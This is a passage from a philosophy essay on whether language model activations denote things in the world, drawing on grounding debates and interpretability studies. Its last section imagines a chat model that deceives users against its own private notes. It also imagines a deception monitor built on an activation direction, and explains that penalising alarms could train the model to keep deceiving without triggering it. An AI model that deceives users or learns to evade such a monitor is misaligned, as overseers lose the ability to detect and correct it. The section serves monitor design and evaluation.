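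For a language model, we have to ask whether corrections keep its states in line with text or with the world. If a country moves its capital, training on the old text still rewards the old answer. The model's answer changes only when developers train it on newer text or a search tool adds a newer page to its input. Journalists and editors do most of the reference maintenance by noticing the move and writing about it.

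### The Vector Grounding Problem

In 1990 Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything without a person to interpret them. He compared the computer to someone who knows no Chinese and tries to learn it from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more Chinese. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière raised the same problem for language models, which compute with vectors (lists of numbers) instead of symbols. In the published version (2026), they conclude that a language model's states can be about things outside language, even if the model has no camera or body.

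Researchers use "grounding" for several different relations, and Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects a state for "dog" with |
|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | The system's sensory or motor representations, such as an image of a dog |
| Relational | Representations of related words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | Another speaker's understanding of the word, which the two speakers adjust to each other |
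| Epistemic | A store of information about dogs |

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves the problem. The other four kinds of grounding connect representations with other representations, whose subject matter then has to be explained too. They make an exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in inferences. Giving a model visual input is therefore not enough. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, connects its states for words with its states for pictures, but its training rewards only correct matching. In a blog post about the final paper, they say that the more interesting cases are now robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training connects perception and action with success.

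Their account of referential grounding takes two conditions from teleosemantics. A state must carry information about the thing it refers to, perhaps through a long causal chain, and evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because it carries that information.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think text satisfies the first condition indirectly, because the people who wrote it perceive the world and act in it. Even the order of words can reflect the world, as when "I came, I saw, I conquered" lists events in the order they happened. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) points out that people constantly write about things that are absent, past, false or fictional, so the word "coconut" is poor evidence that a coconut is nearby. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that their argument relies on patterns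 across a huge body of text, which may reflect the world even if individual words often don't.

The selection condition is harder to meet, because a language model's immediate function is to predict the next token. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this its *proximate* function and argue that training can also give it *ultimate* functions, which it performs by predicting tokens. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, similarly warn against inferring from the training objective that a model only predicts tokens. They are right, but we still need evidence for any particular further function.

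The main evidence comes from tuning on human preferences. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers and always choose the more accurate one, and developers adjust the model to make such answers more likely. The states that help it give accurate answers persist because of how they relate to the facts. The argument still holds if the model makes mistakes, because it requires only that accuracy be the standard of success. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that helpfulness and harmlessness also depend on the world, since advice that sounds helpful may not work.

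Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, finds it odd that a procedure as marginal as tuning could determine whether a model has content, because pretraining is what makes these models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that being impressive and having content are different things. A complicated machine may have no states with content, even though a simple animal can. This is a good answer, but it doesn't extend the argument to every state in a tuned model. If the judges checked answers about medicine but none about bridges, the tuning doesn't support the claim that a state denotes the Golden Gate Bridge.

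Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pretraining alone is sometimes enough. People can describe the same situation in a vast number of ways. A network that memorised the descriptions would soon run out of capacity, so it may do better to track the situation and use that to predict the next words. They expect this mainly in restricted domains such as board games, where fixed rules connect the situation with the text.

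### Do models represent only human representations?

*Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks* challenges views of this kind on the grounds that training on human-made data may have selected states for their relation to human representations rather than to the world. The standards of success used in training may also be human representations. If defenders cannot meet this challenge, the states represent only how certain groups of people represent the world.

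*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (ICML 2026) accepts this conclusion. It argues that a pretrained model's states represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, also rejects the appeal to teleosemantics. Cojocariu holds that living things achieve grounding by encountering a world that matters to them, and that language only coordinates with it.

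The argument about human beliefs is serious because a model can score higher by tracking what its judges believe than by tracking the truth. Suppose judges compare 1,000 pairs of answers, each with one true answer and one false one. They choose the true answer in 900 pairs and, because of a shared misconception, the false one in the other 100. The model gains a point when it agrees with the judges and loses one when it disagrees. A state that always led it to the true answer would earn it 900 − 100 = 800 points, while a state that led it to whatever the judges believe would earn it 1,000.

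The agent in the yard was worse off when it turned at shadows, which was a reason to exclude shadows from what its unit denoted. Here the model gains points from the judges' mistakes, so the same reasoning favours "what the judges believe" over "what is true".

Developers can change the result by checking the judgments and reversing the 100 mistakes. The state that tracks the truth then earns 1,000 points, and the one that tracks the judges' first opinions earns 800. This checking is a kind of reference maintenance, although people outside the model do it. If the developers check against an encyclopedia, the reward still depends on what the encyclopedia contains. The case for distal content is stronger when a measurement settles the reward, for example when the model predicts tomorrow's temperature and is scored against a thermometer reading.

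Coelho Mollo and Millière reply to the worry about mediation that people depend on testimony too. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can still think about it. They regard a language model as one more link in the chain that passes such knowledge on. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, which disagrees with Steffen Koch, reports his similar proposal that a name in a model's output refers to whoever the writers of the training text meant by it.

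The reply shows that content can survive human mediation, but it doesn't directly answer the challenge about selection. A defender can extend it with the example of a student who learns about uranium only from a textbook, and whose teacher marks her only by the book's answer key. She gets her marks for matching the key, even where the key is wrong, but nobody would say her thoughts are about the key.

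But unlike a model trained only on text, the student has handled metals and felt heat, so she can connect what the book says with things she knows first-hand. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge in their blog post that a model's complete dependence on mediation is a substantial difference from living things. In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) takes the middle position that language models may have a derivative kind of reference, inherited from the relations people have built up around words.

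Neither side has an answer that covers every state in a language model. How much mediation matters depends partly on how closely a text is tied to its subject, which varies a great deal between the following three cases.

### Board states in Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer network, on 20 million games that a program generated from random legal moves. They did not give it the rules or a picture of the board. After training, about 0.01% of its top predictions were illegal moves.

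The researchers then trained probes to tell from the network's activity whether each square was black, white or empty. Their best non-linear probe was wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with 26.2% for probes trained on an untrained network. They also altered the activity so that the probe read a different board, and checked whether the model's predictions were the legal moves on that new board. Measured against the new board, the predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors before the alteration and 0.12 after it. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could reach, where the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

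Linear probes, which can only add up activations with fixed weights, had error rates above 20%. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues found that this was partly because of the labels. As Coelho Mollo and Millière describe it, the network has directions for "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" and "yours" depend on whose turn it is. When Nanda and colleagues flipped a square from "yours" to "mine", the predicted moves changed accordingly. "Black" was therefore a poor label for what the network tracked, although a probe could detect it. This is a mild example of a mismatch Coelho Mollo and Millière warn about, that a model's contents may not match human concepts at all.

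The training feedback favours interpreting the state as "this square is mine", because whether the next move is legal depends on who holds the square. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) raises the objection that a language model acquires such representations by predicting text, whereas many theories of meaning require embodied action. Dewey and Bickhard would agree. On Shea's theory, the objection matters less here than usual, because the list of moves completely determines the board. The program's games involved no physical discs, so the state of a square is an abstract fact, like the sum of a column of figures.

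This also limits the conclusion, because the training gives us no reason to say that the state denotes a plastic disc. We could provide a reason by training a model on records of physical games in which players sometimes forgot to turn a disc over and then played on from the board in front of them. The actual board would then differ from the one the rules imply. If the model learned to predict the later moves by tracking these mistakes, the discs' actual positions would have corrected its states.

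*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa et al., 2025) suggests another candidate. When a model trained on Othello moves reconstructed the board incorrectly, the wrong board often allowed the same legal next moves as the right one. The model may therefore represent only as much of the board as it needs to choose a legal move. To test this, researchers could compare the model's states for two boards that allow the same moves now but different ones later. If the states distinguish the boards from the start, and the model uses the difference when the later moves come, "the state of the square" is the better label.

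### Places on a map

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave Llama 2 models the names of nearly 40,000 places around the world and trained linear probes to read each place's latitude and longitude from the activations. For the largest model, the probe accounted for about 91% of the variation in the coordinates of places it had not been trained on, but only about 46% within New York City. They found a similar pattern for time. Williams describes how activity along certain dimensions orders historical events, with one event's value falling between those of an earlier and a later event.

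Such a match between a network and the world is a *structural correspondence*. Williams agrees with Shea that it can help determine content only if it explains the system's success at some task. Otherwise, the match may be a coincidence, since almost any structure corresponds to some other, or the network may be using a third structure that happens to resemble the map.

Texts contain such a structure. In 2009 the psychologists Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan analysed newspaper articles and found that cities close together in the United States tend to appear in similar contexts. They could estimate the relative positions of the 50 largest cities from these similarities alone. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of "Paris", which a model learns to associate with "France" and "capital", and calls such associations patterns in human language about the world,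 not patterns in the world itself.

Training on text therefore favours the interpretation "where texts place this town" over "where this town is". Mapmakers have sometimes added invented towns to their maps to catch people who copied them. If enough guidebooks repeated such an entry, training would reward a model for giving the town a location, although the town does not exist. But much of what people write about distances and journeys is accurate because other people travelled or measured, so a defender of the testimony reply can still say that the state denotes the real location indirectly, through their reports.

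The case that the state denotes real places would be stronger if the model used the coordinates and if real positions affected its training feedback. To test whether the model uses the coordinates, researchers could change its state along the direction for longitude while it answers "Which of these towns is further east?" They would check whether the answer changes as predicted while answers about the towns' populations stay the same. Real positions would affect the feedback if, for example, developers trained a model to plan delivery routes and rewarded it according to how long the vans took. If a published map put a bridge in the wrong place, following the map would reduce the model's reward, and training would push the state towards the bridge's actual position.

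### Counting the characters in a line

Some texts have a maximum line width, so the writer has to start a new line whenever the next word won't fit. Anthropic's *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025) investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these line breaks. The researchers took ordinary prose, removed its line breaks and put in new ones at fixed widths, from 15 to 150 characters. The model receives tokens of varying lengths, which makes the task harder because it has to work out how many characters they contain.

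They found that the model keeps a running count of the characters in the current line. As the count rises, the activity moves along a curve, and six dimensions capture about 95% of its variation. Other parts of the network compare the count with the width of earlier lines to estimate how much room is left, and the model then checks this against the length of the next word. When they replaced the activity for one count with the activity for another, the model's prediction of a line break changed accordingly.

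Here the training feedback favours a content that is about text. If the count is wrong, the model is likely to predict a line break in the wrong place, and the recorded text will show the error. Human mediation does not weaken this claim, because the characters are part of the text rather than something it describes. A label is easier to justify from pretraining alone here than in the other two cases.

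The count can also be wrong. The researchers found that inserting the characters "@@" into a line could disrupt the model's estimate of its position, and they compared this to a visual illusion. The state is mistaken relative to the actual number of characters, and the model predicts the line break poorly as a result.

But even here the state might denote something more distal, the space a line takes up, because people originally broke lines to fit a page or a screen. In the researchers' texts, this space always matches the number of characters, because they set the widths in characters. The two differ in a terminal window that gives a Chinese character twice the width of a Latin letter. A researcher could train a model on text wrapped to fit such a window and then test it on lines that mix the two scripts. If the state rose by two for each Chinese character, and the model used that value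 to predict the breaks, "width on the screen" would be a better label than "number of characters".

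## What can be claimed when the loop is missing

Training feedback supports the character count's label. For many other states, researchers have found no feedback that depends on the thing named. Nobody has shown, for example, that any error or reward in Claude 3 Sonnet's training depended on the actual Golden Gate Bridge. A researcher who still wants to say what such a state is about can appeal to the purposes of the model's users or to the way people correct its output, or can treat the content as part of the researcher's own explanation. Otherwise, the researcher has to make a weaker claim.

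### Functions from use

The first option comes from *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, which proposes that a system and its parts get their functions from what people use the system for, whatever its training history. It calls these *deployment functions*.

The philosopher Robert Cummins offers a weaker notion of function, on which a part's function is only its causal role in the whole. A part that stops contributing then has a different role but has not malfunctioned. Deployment functions allow for malfunction and error, but so do functions from training history. The argument for replacing training-history functions with deployment functions therefore rests on what researchers want to explain, which includes how a model will fail in its present uses.

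The proposal used Roman concrete to answer Hurshman, who denies that engineers' intentions can give functions to parts they do not understand. But if Roman builders kept to a recipe because earlier harbour walls had lasted, the concrete's minerals also had a history of success, and Millikan or Shea could explain their function without mentioning deployment. The theories disagree about the first batch ever poured. On the deployment view, its minerals already had a function, but Hurshman could say that they were just a lucky accident. A network that people use for something nobody trained it to do is like that first batch, so the later walls don't settle whether its parts have functions.

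If Hurshman is wrong, deployment can provide distal content that training on text could not. Suppose a company deploys a model to answer questions about bridges, and one of the model's states helps by carrying information about the Golden Gate Bridge. The state then has the function of carrying that information. If the training texts gave the wrong length for the bridge and the state led the model to repeat it, the state would misrepresent the bridge, even though it matched the texts.

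The disadvantage is still that content depends on the user. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) notes that philosophers disagree about whether an artifact's function depends on its designers' intentions or its users' practices. The deployment proposal allows both, so even a single copy of a model can have conflicting functions. Suppose a fraudster tries to use a company's chatbot to write fake invoices, and an internal state makes it refuse. The state works properly by the company's standard but malfunctions by the fraudster's. Examining the network would not reveal this conflict, because it comes from what the company and the fraudster want.

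Unwanted behaviour is a harder problem. People do not usually deploy a chatbot so that it will deceive them, so a state that contributes only to deceiving them has no deployment function to give it content. Yet the proposal is meant partly to help predict such failures. A defender could look for something useful that the same state does, such as helping the model recognise scams, but it may not do anything useful.

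### Content as a gloss

A researcher can also keep the label but deny that it reports a further fact about the state. Egan (2018), in *The Nature and Function of Content in Computational Models*, defends this view of the representations that cognitive scientists posit. Her main example is David Marr's theory of early vision, in which a mechanism smooths the image on the retina and calculates how the brightness changes across it. If we leave out the smoothing and consider a single row of pixels, the calculation for each pixel is

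left neighbour − 2 × pixel + right neighbour

For a row with brightness 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50, the results for the four inner pixels are 0, 40, −40 and 0. The change of sign from 40 to −40 shows where the brightness jumps.

In Marr's theory of vision, early visual processing produces a structure called EDGE. Egan says Marr could have called it "INTERNAL STRUCTURE #17" instead. The explanation of how we see consists of the mathematical function, the steps that compute it, and the fact that jumps in light intensity in our surroundings usually occur at physically significant places, such as the boundaries of objects. "This structure represents an edge" is shorthand for these facts. Egan calls it an *intentional gloss*, meant to connect the mathematics with the ability the theory set out to explain.

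The mathematics stays the same when the gloss changes. In another example from Egan's *How to Think about Mental Content*, the brain guides a hand to an object by subtracting the hand's position from the object's. A mariner could use the same subtraction to set a course for buried treasure.

On this view, error also depends on the gloss. In poor light, a shadow may produce the structure that Marr called EDGE. The mechanism has done its usual calculation, and we call the result a mistake only because we have glossed the structure as "edge". Egan treats the frog similarly. "Fly" is a good gloss for explaining how the frog lives in its environment, and "small dark moving thing" for explaining how its eyes work. Egan's account therefore leaves Millikan and Neander no further fact to disagree about.

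This would spare interpretability researchers a long argument about the bridge feature. They could say the feature represents the bridge when explaining the model's answers about San Francisco, and mentions of the bridge when explaining how the model predicts text. But content would no longer help explain the model's failures, as they wanted it to. "The model mistook a cow for a horse" would only describe a failure in familiar terms.

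Egan lets researchers apply a gloss only if they can explain how the system uses the structure to do its task, so a label that only matches a correlation would not qualify. Her account also assumes that they know, as Marr did, which function the mechanism computes. Interpretability researchers have all of a network's weights but often cannot identify a familiar function that a given part computes. They have come close for the character count but are much further off for the bridge feature, so "Golden Gate Bridge" is shorthand for an explanation that is mostly missing.

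In *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, Heemskerk (2025) argues that content sometimes does belong to the explanation itself. He accepts two conditions that he finds in Egan's work. A different content would have to change what the system does or how it does it, and something other than the researcher's convenience would have to determine the content. He argues that Chang and Tsao's 2017 study of face recognition meets both, because what the system can distinguish and decode limits the contents that a researcher can assign. He allows these limits to leave more than one candidate, as long as the content is definite enough to explain something.

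Suppose a state responds to faces, and the alternative label is "two dots above a curved line". If later stages process a drawing of two dots above a curved line differently from a face, that difference is evidence against the alternative label, and this evidence does not depend on anybody's interests. The same approach could help a researcher choose between "the Golden Gate Bridge" and "any suspension bridge" as the label for a language model's state. It helps less in choosing between the bridge and reports of it, because a network that receives only reports cannot distinguish the two.

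### Correction by the people who read the output

Leighton argues in *Do LLMs Speak?* that a language model takes part in linguistic practice if it can respond appropriately to what people say, repair misunderstandings and adjust when corrected. In one example, a user asks what Paris is known for, and the model mentions the Louvre. The user explains that they meant Paris, Texas, and the model describes the town's replica of the Eiffel Tower. On this account, as in Dewey's example of pointing at a flower, meaning depends on what people do together with a sign.

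Leighton sets three conditions for treating a statement as about the world. People must be able to challenge it publicly, it must be open to revision, and the practice must let observations and failed actions count against it. For example, if somebody says that a train arrives at 3 p.m. and it has not come by 3:15, people should stop relying on the statement and find out what went wrong. The statement doesn't have to change by itself when the world does. People can revise it, as they revise a map of Pittsburgh to add a new street.

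A model's statement about train times can meet these conditions even if no train ever affected its training. Leighton concedes that causal theorists and teleosemanticists would ask for more, and concludes only that outputs take part in people's reasoning. Whether the outputs are also about the world depends on which theory one applies.

Leighton's argument applies to outputs and is hard to extend to internal states. The user who says "I meant Paris, Texas" corrects a sentence, and nobody in the conversation challenges a direction in the activations. A state might get its content from its contribution to sentences that people accept or correct. But this idea is close to the deployment proposal, and a researcher would again have to work out what the state contributes. The correction may also leave no lasting trace in the model. Leighton points out that the model might make the same mistake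 if the user asks the same question in a new conversation.

Researchers correct their labels for features, as Templeton and colleagues did when they rejected "typo in code" in favor of "error in code". By Leighton's standards, this gives the *label* a meaning, because people can challenge and withdraw it. But this doesn't show that the feature has a meaning, since geologists can also correct each other's descriptions of a rock without the rock being about anything.

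### Matching the wording to the evidence

A researcher who finds all these options too costly can choose a weaker verb. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish three levels at which neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers talk about representation:

1. Information. The state depends statistically on something, as a rat's brain activity might depend on the texture of a maze's walls.
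2. Usability. The information is relevant to the system's goals, or is in a form that the rest of the system could easily read, or both. Wall texture is irrelevant to a rat that only has to find its way through the maze, but relevant to one that could climb out.
3. Actual use. The state affects what the system does, or affects another part of it.

They do not rank the levels, because each suits different research. But when researchers use the word "representation" for more than one level, it can be unclear which they mean. At a conference in 2024, they asked visitors to their poster how those visitors thought about representations and how they used the term in print. Some visitors thought of representations in terms of actual use but wrote about them in terms of usability, and nobody reported the reverse.

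Three more precise wordings, "correlates with", "is usable for" and "is used as", correspond to the levels. Saying that a state "denotes" something is a stronger claim, because a state can be in use while its content remains uncertain. Baker and colleagues give the example of the frog. Biologists have known for decades which part of its brain controls its strikes at prey, but they have not settled what activity in that part represents.

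| Wording | Evidence needed | The bridge label rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Correlates with | Activity on new inputs, including inputs that separate the label from its rivals | "Strong activity in 34M/31164353 correlates with references to the Golden Gate Bridge." |
| Is usable for | A simple decoder that succeeds on new inputs, and a task for which the information matters | "34M/31164353 is usable for telling whether a passage refers to the Golden Gate Bridge." |
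| Is used as | Changes to the state, within its normal range, that alter the output in the way the label predicts | "In answering questions about San Francisco, the model uses 34M/31164353 as a sign that the Golden Gate Bridge is the topic." |
| Denotes | Evidence of use, a theory of what makes the state correct or mistaken, and evidence that the state meets the theory's conditions | "34M/31164353 denotes the Golden Gate Bridge, and is mistaken when the model is reading a menu from a pizzeria of that name." |

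The published evidence supports "correlates with" for strong activity of the Golden Gate Bridge feature. It only partly supports "is usable for", because Templeton and colleagues had difficulty measuring how often the feature is inactive when a text is about the bridge. Holding the feature at ten times its maximum shows that it can affect the output, but showing that it "is used as" a representation of the bridge requires smaller changes and a particular task. Gurnee and colleagues' swaps of "spider" and "ant" are better evidence for a claim of this kind.

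Baker and colleagues give an example of a claim limited to usability. In an image classifier trained only to name objects, a simple decoder can read an object's pose from the middle layers, but not from the input or the output. Saying that the middle layers "represent pose" could suggest that the classifier relies on pose, which decoding doesn't show. Saying that pose is easy to decode from those layers avoids that suggestion. The stronger wording is justified when we say that the fusiform face area, a region of the human brain, represents faces, because electrical stimulation there makes people see face-like images, and damage to it impairs face recognition while sparing other visual abilities.

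However, an effect on behaviour is not enough to show that a state "is used as" a sign of something. A stroke could change how a frog catches prey, but not because of anything the damaged tissue indicated. The effect has to fit the label. If suppressing a "bridge" state makes a model worse at every question about California, the researcher has found a state the model uses, but not one it uses as a sign of the bridge.

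### A monitor for deception

Safety engineers could build an alarm on an internal state that seems to show when a model is deceiving its users. Suppose a company's chat model writes private notes before each reply, and the engineers call a reply deceptive if it contradicts what the notes state as true. They find a direction that is strongly active during deceptive replies, label it "deception", and set an alarm to go off when the direction's activation passes a threshold.

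They test the alarm on 10,000 replies that were not used to find the direction. It goes off for 180 of the 200 deceptive replies and 98 of the 9,800 honest ones, or 1%. Reviewers who read only the 278 flagged replies would find 90% of the deceptive replies, and about 65% of what they read would be deceptive.

This is enough to justify using the alarm on similar conversations, whatever the direction denotes. But the engineers have to watch how common deception is. If only 20 replies in 10,000 were deceptive and the alarm's error rates stayed the same, it would flag 18 of them and about 100 honest ones, so only about 15% of its alarms would be correct.

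The company then gives the model a new job, writing monthly financial reports. Nearly all the deception in the test came from conversations about secrets, alibis and tricks, so the company can't tell from the results whether the direction responds to the model's own deception or just to the language of such conversations. Out of 200 false reports written in ordinary accounting prose, the alarm might catch about 180 if the direction responds to the model's deception, but hardly any if it responds to the language.

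The engineers can check this before the change by collecting 100 honest summaries of crime novels and 100 replies that give a customer a false delivery date. If the alarm goes off for 80 of the summaries and 5 of the false dates, "talk of deception" is a better label than "deception". This still tests only correlation, but it is a much better test than checking another 10,000 ordinary conversations.

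The engineers would learn more from evidence that the model uses the direction. Suppose interventions show that the model uses it to keep a false story consistent, and that suppressing it makes the model contradict itself or return to what is in its notes. A false financial report also has to be consistent, so the engineers would have some reason to expect the direction to be active there, even before seeing any false reports.

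Claiming that the direction denotes something would add a standard for judging whether its activity is correct. Suppose it is active while the model honestly summarises a crime novel. If it denotes deception by the model, this activity is a mistake, and the engineers can look for the earlier part of the network that causes it. If it denotes talk of deception, the activity is correct, and the engineers need to change their alarm rather than the model, either by using a different direction or by combining this one with another.

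A direction could denote deception and still be an unreliable detector of it. Most of its alarms could be false, just as a beaver's tail slap can denote danger even if most slaps are false alarms, or it could miss half of the real cases. It's also possible for a direction that denotes nothing to give the right answer 99% of the time. Showing that a direction denotes deception therefore doesn't replace testing the alarm on financial reports.

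The difference between correlation and use matters even more if developers train the model with a penalty for setting off the alarm. Gradient descent then favours any weights that keep activation along the direction low. The model may become more honest, or it may keep deceiving people without activating the direction. A correlation gives no reason to expect honesty. If the model *needs* the direction to deceive, suppressing it should make deception harder, although further training might produce a substitute.

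The alarm can work even if no environmental loop runs through the direction, because people can use a state as an indicator of something it does not represent for the system. Baker and colleagues give the example of brain scans, in which scientists treat blood oxygen levels as a sign of neural activity without assuming that they represent anything in the brain. Similarly, the engineers' direction may be a by-product of deception that no feedback ever corrected. It could then indicate something about the model without denoting it, as with the "sycophancy" feature that Chalmers discusses.

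The alarm may even have a loop that the direction lacks. Suppose reviewers check every flagged reply and a random sample of unflagged ones against the model's notes, and the engineers use the results to adjust the threshold and retrain the detector. Whether the model was deceptive then affects what the alarm does later. On Shea's theory, the alarm could come to denote deception by the model, while the direction's content, if any, would stay the same because the model's weights have not changed. The engineers could reasonably call the alarm a deception alarm, but in their notes on the direction they should write "correlates with deception in customer conversations".
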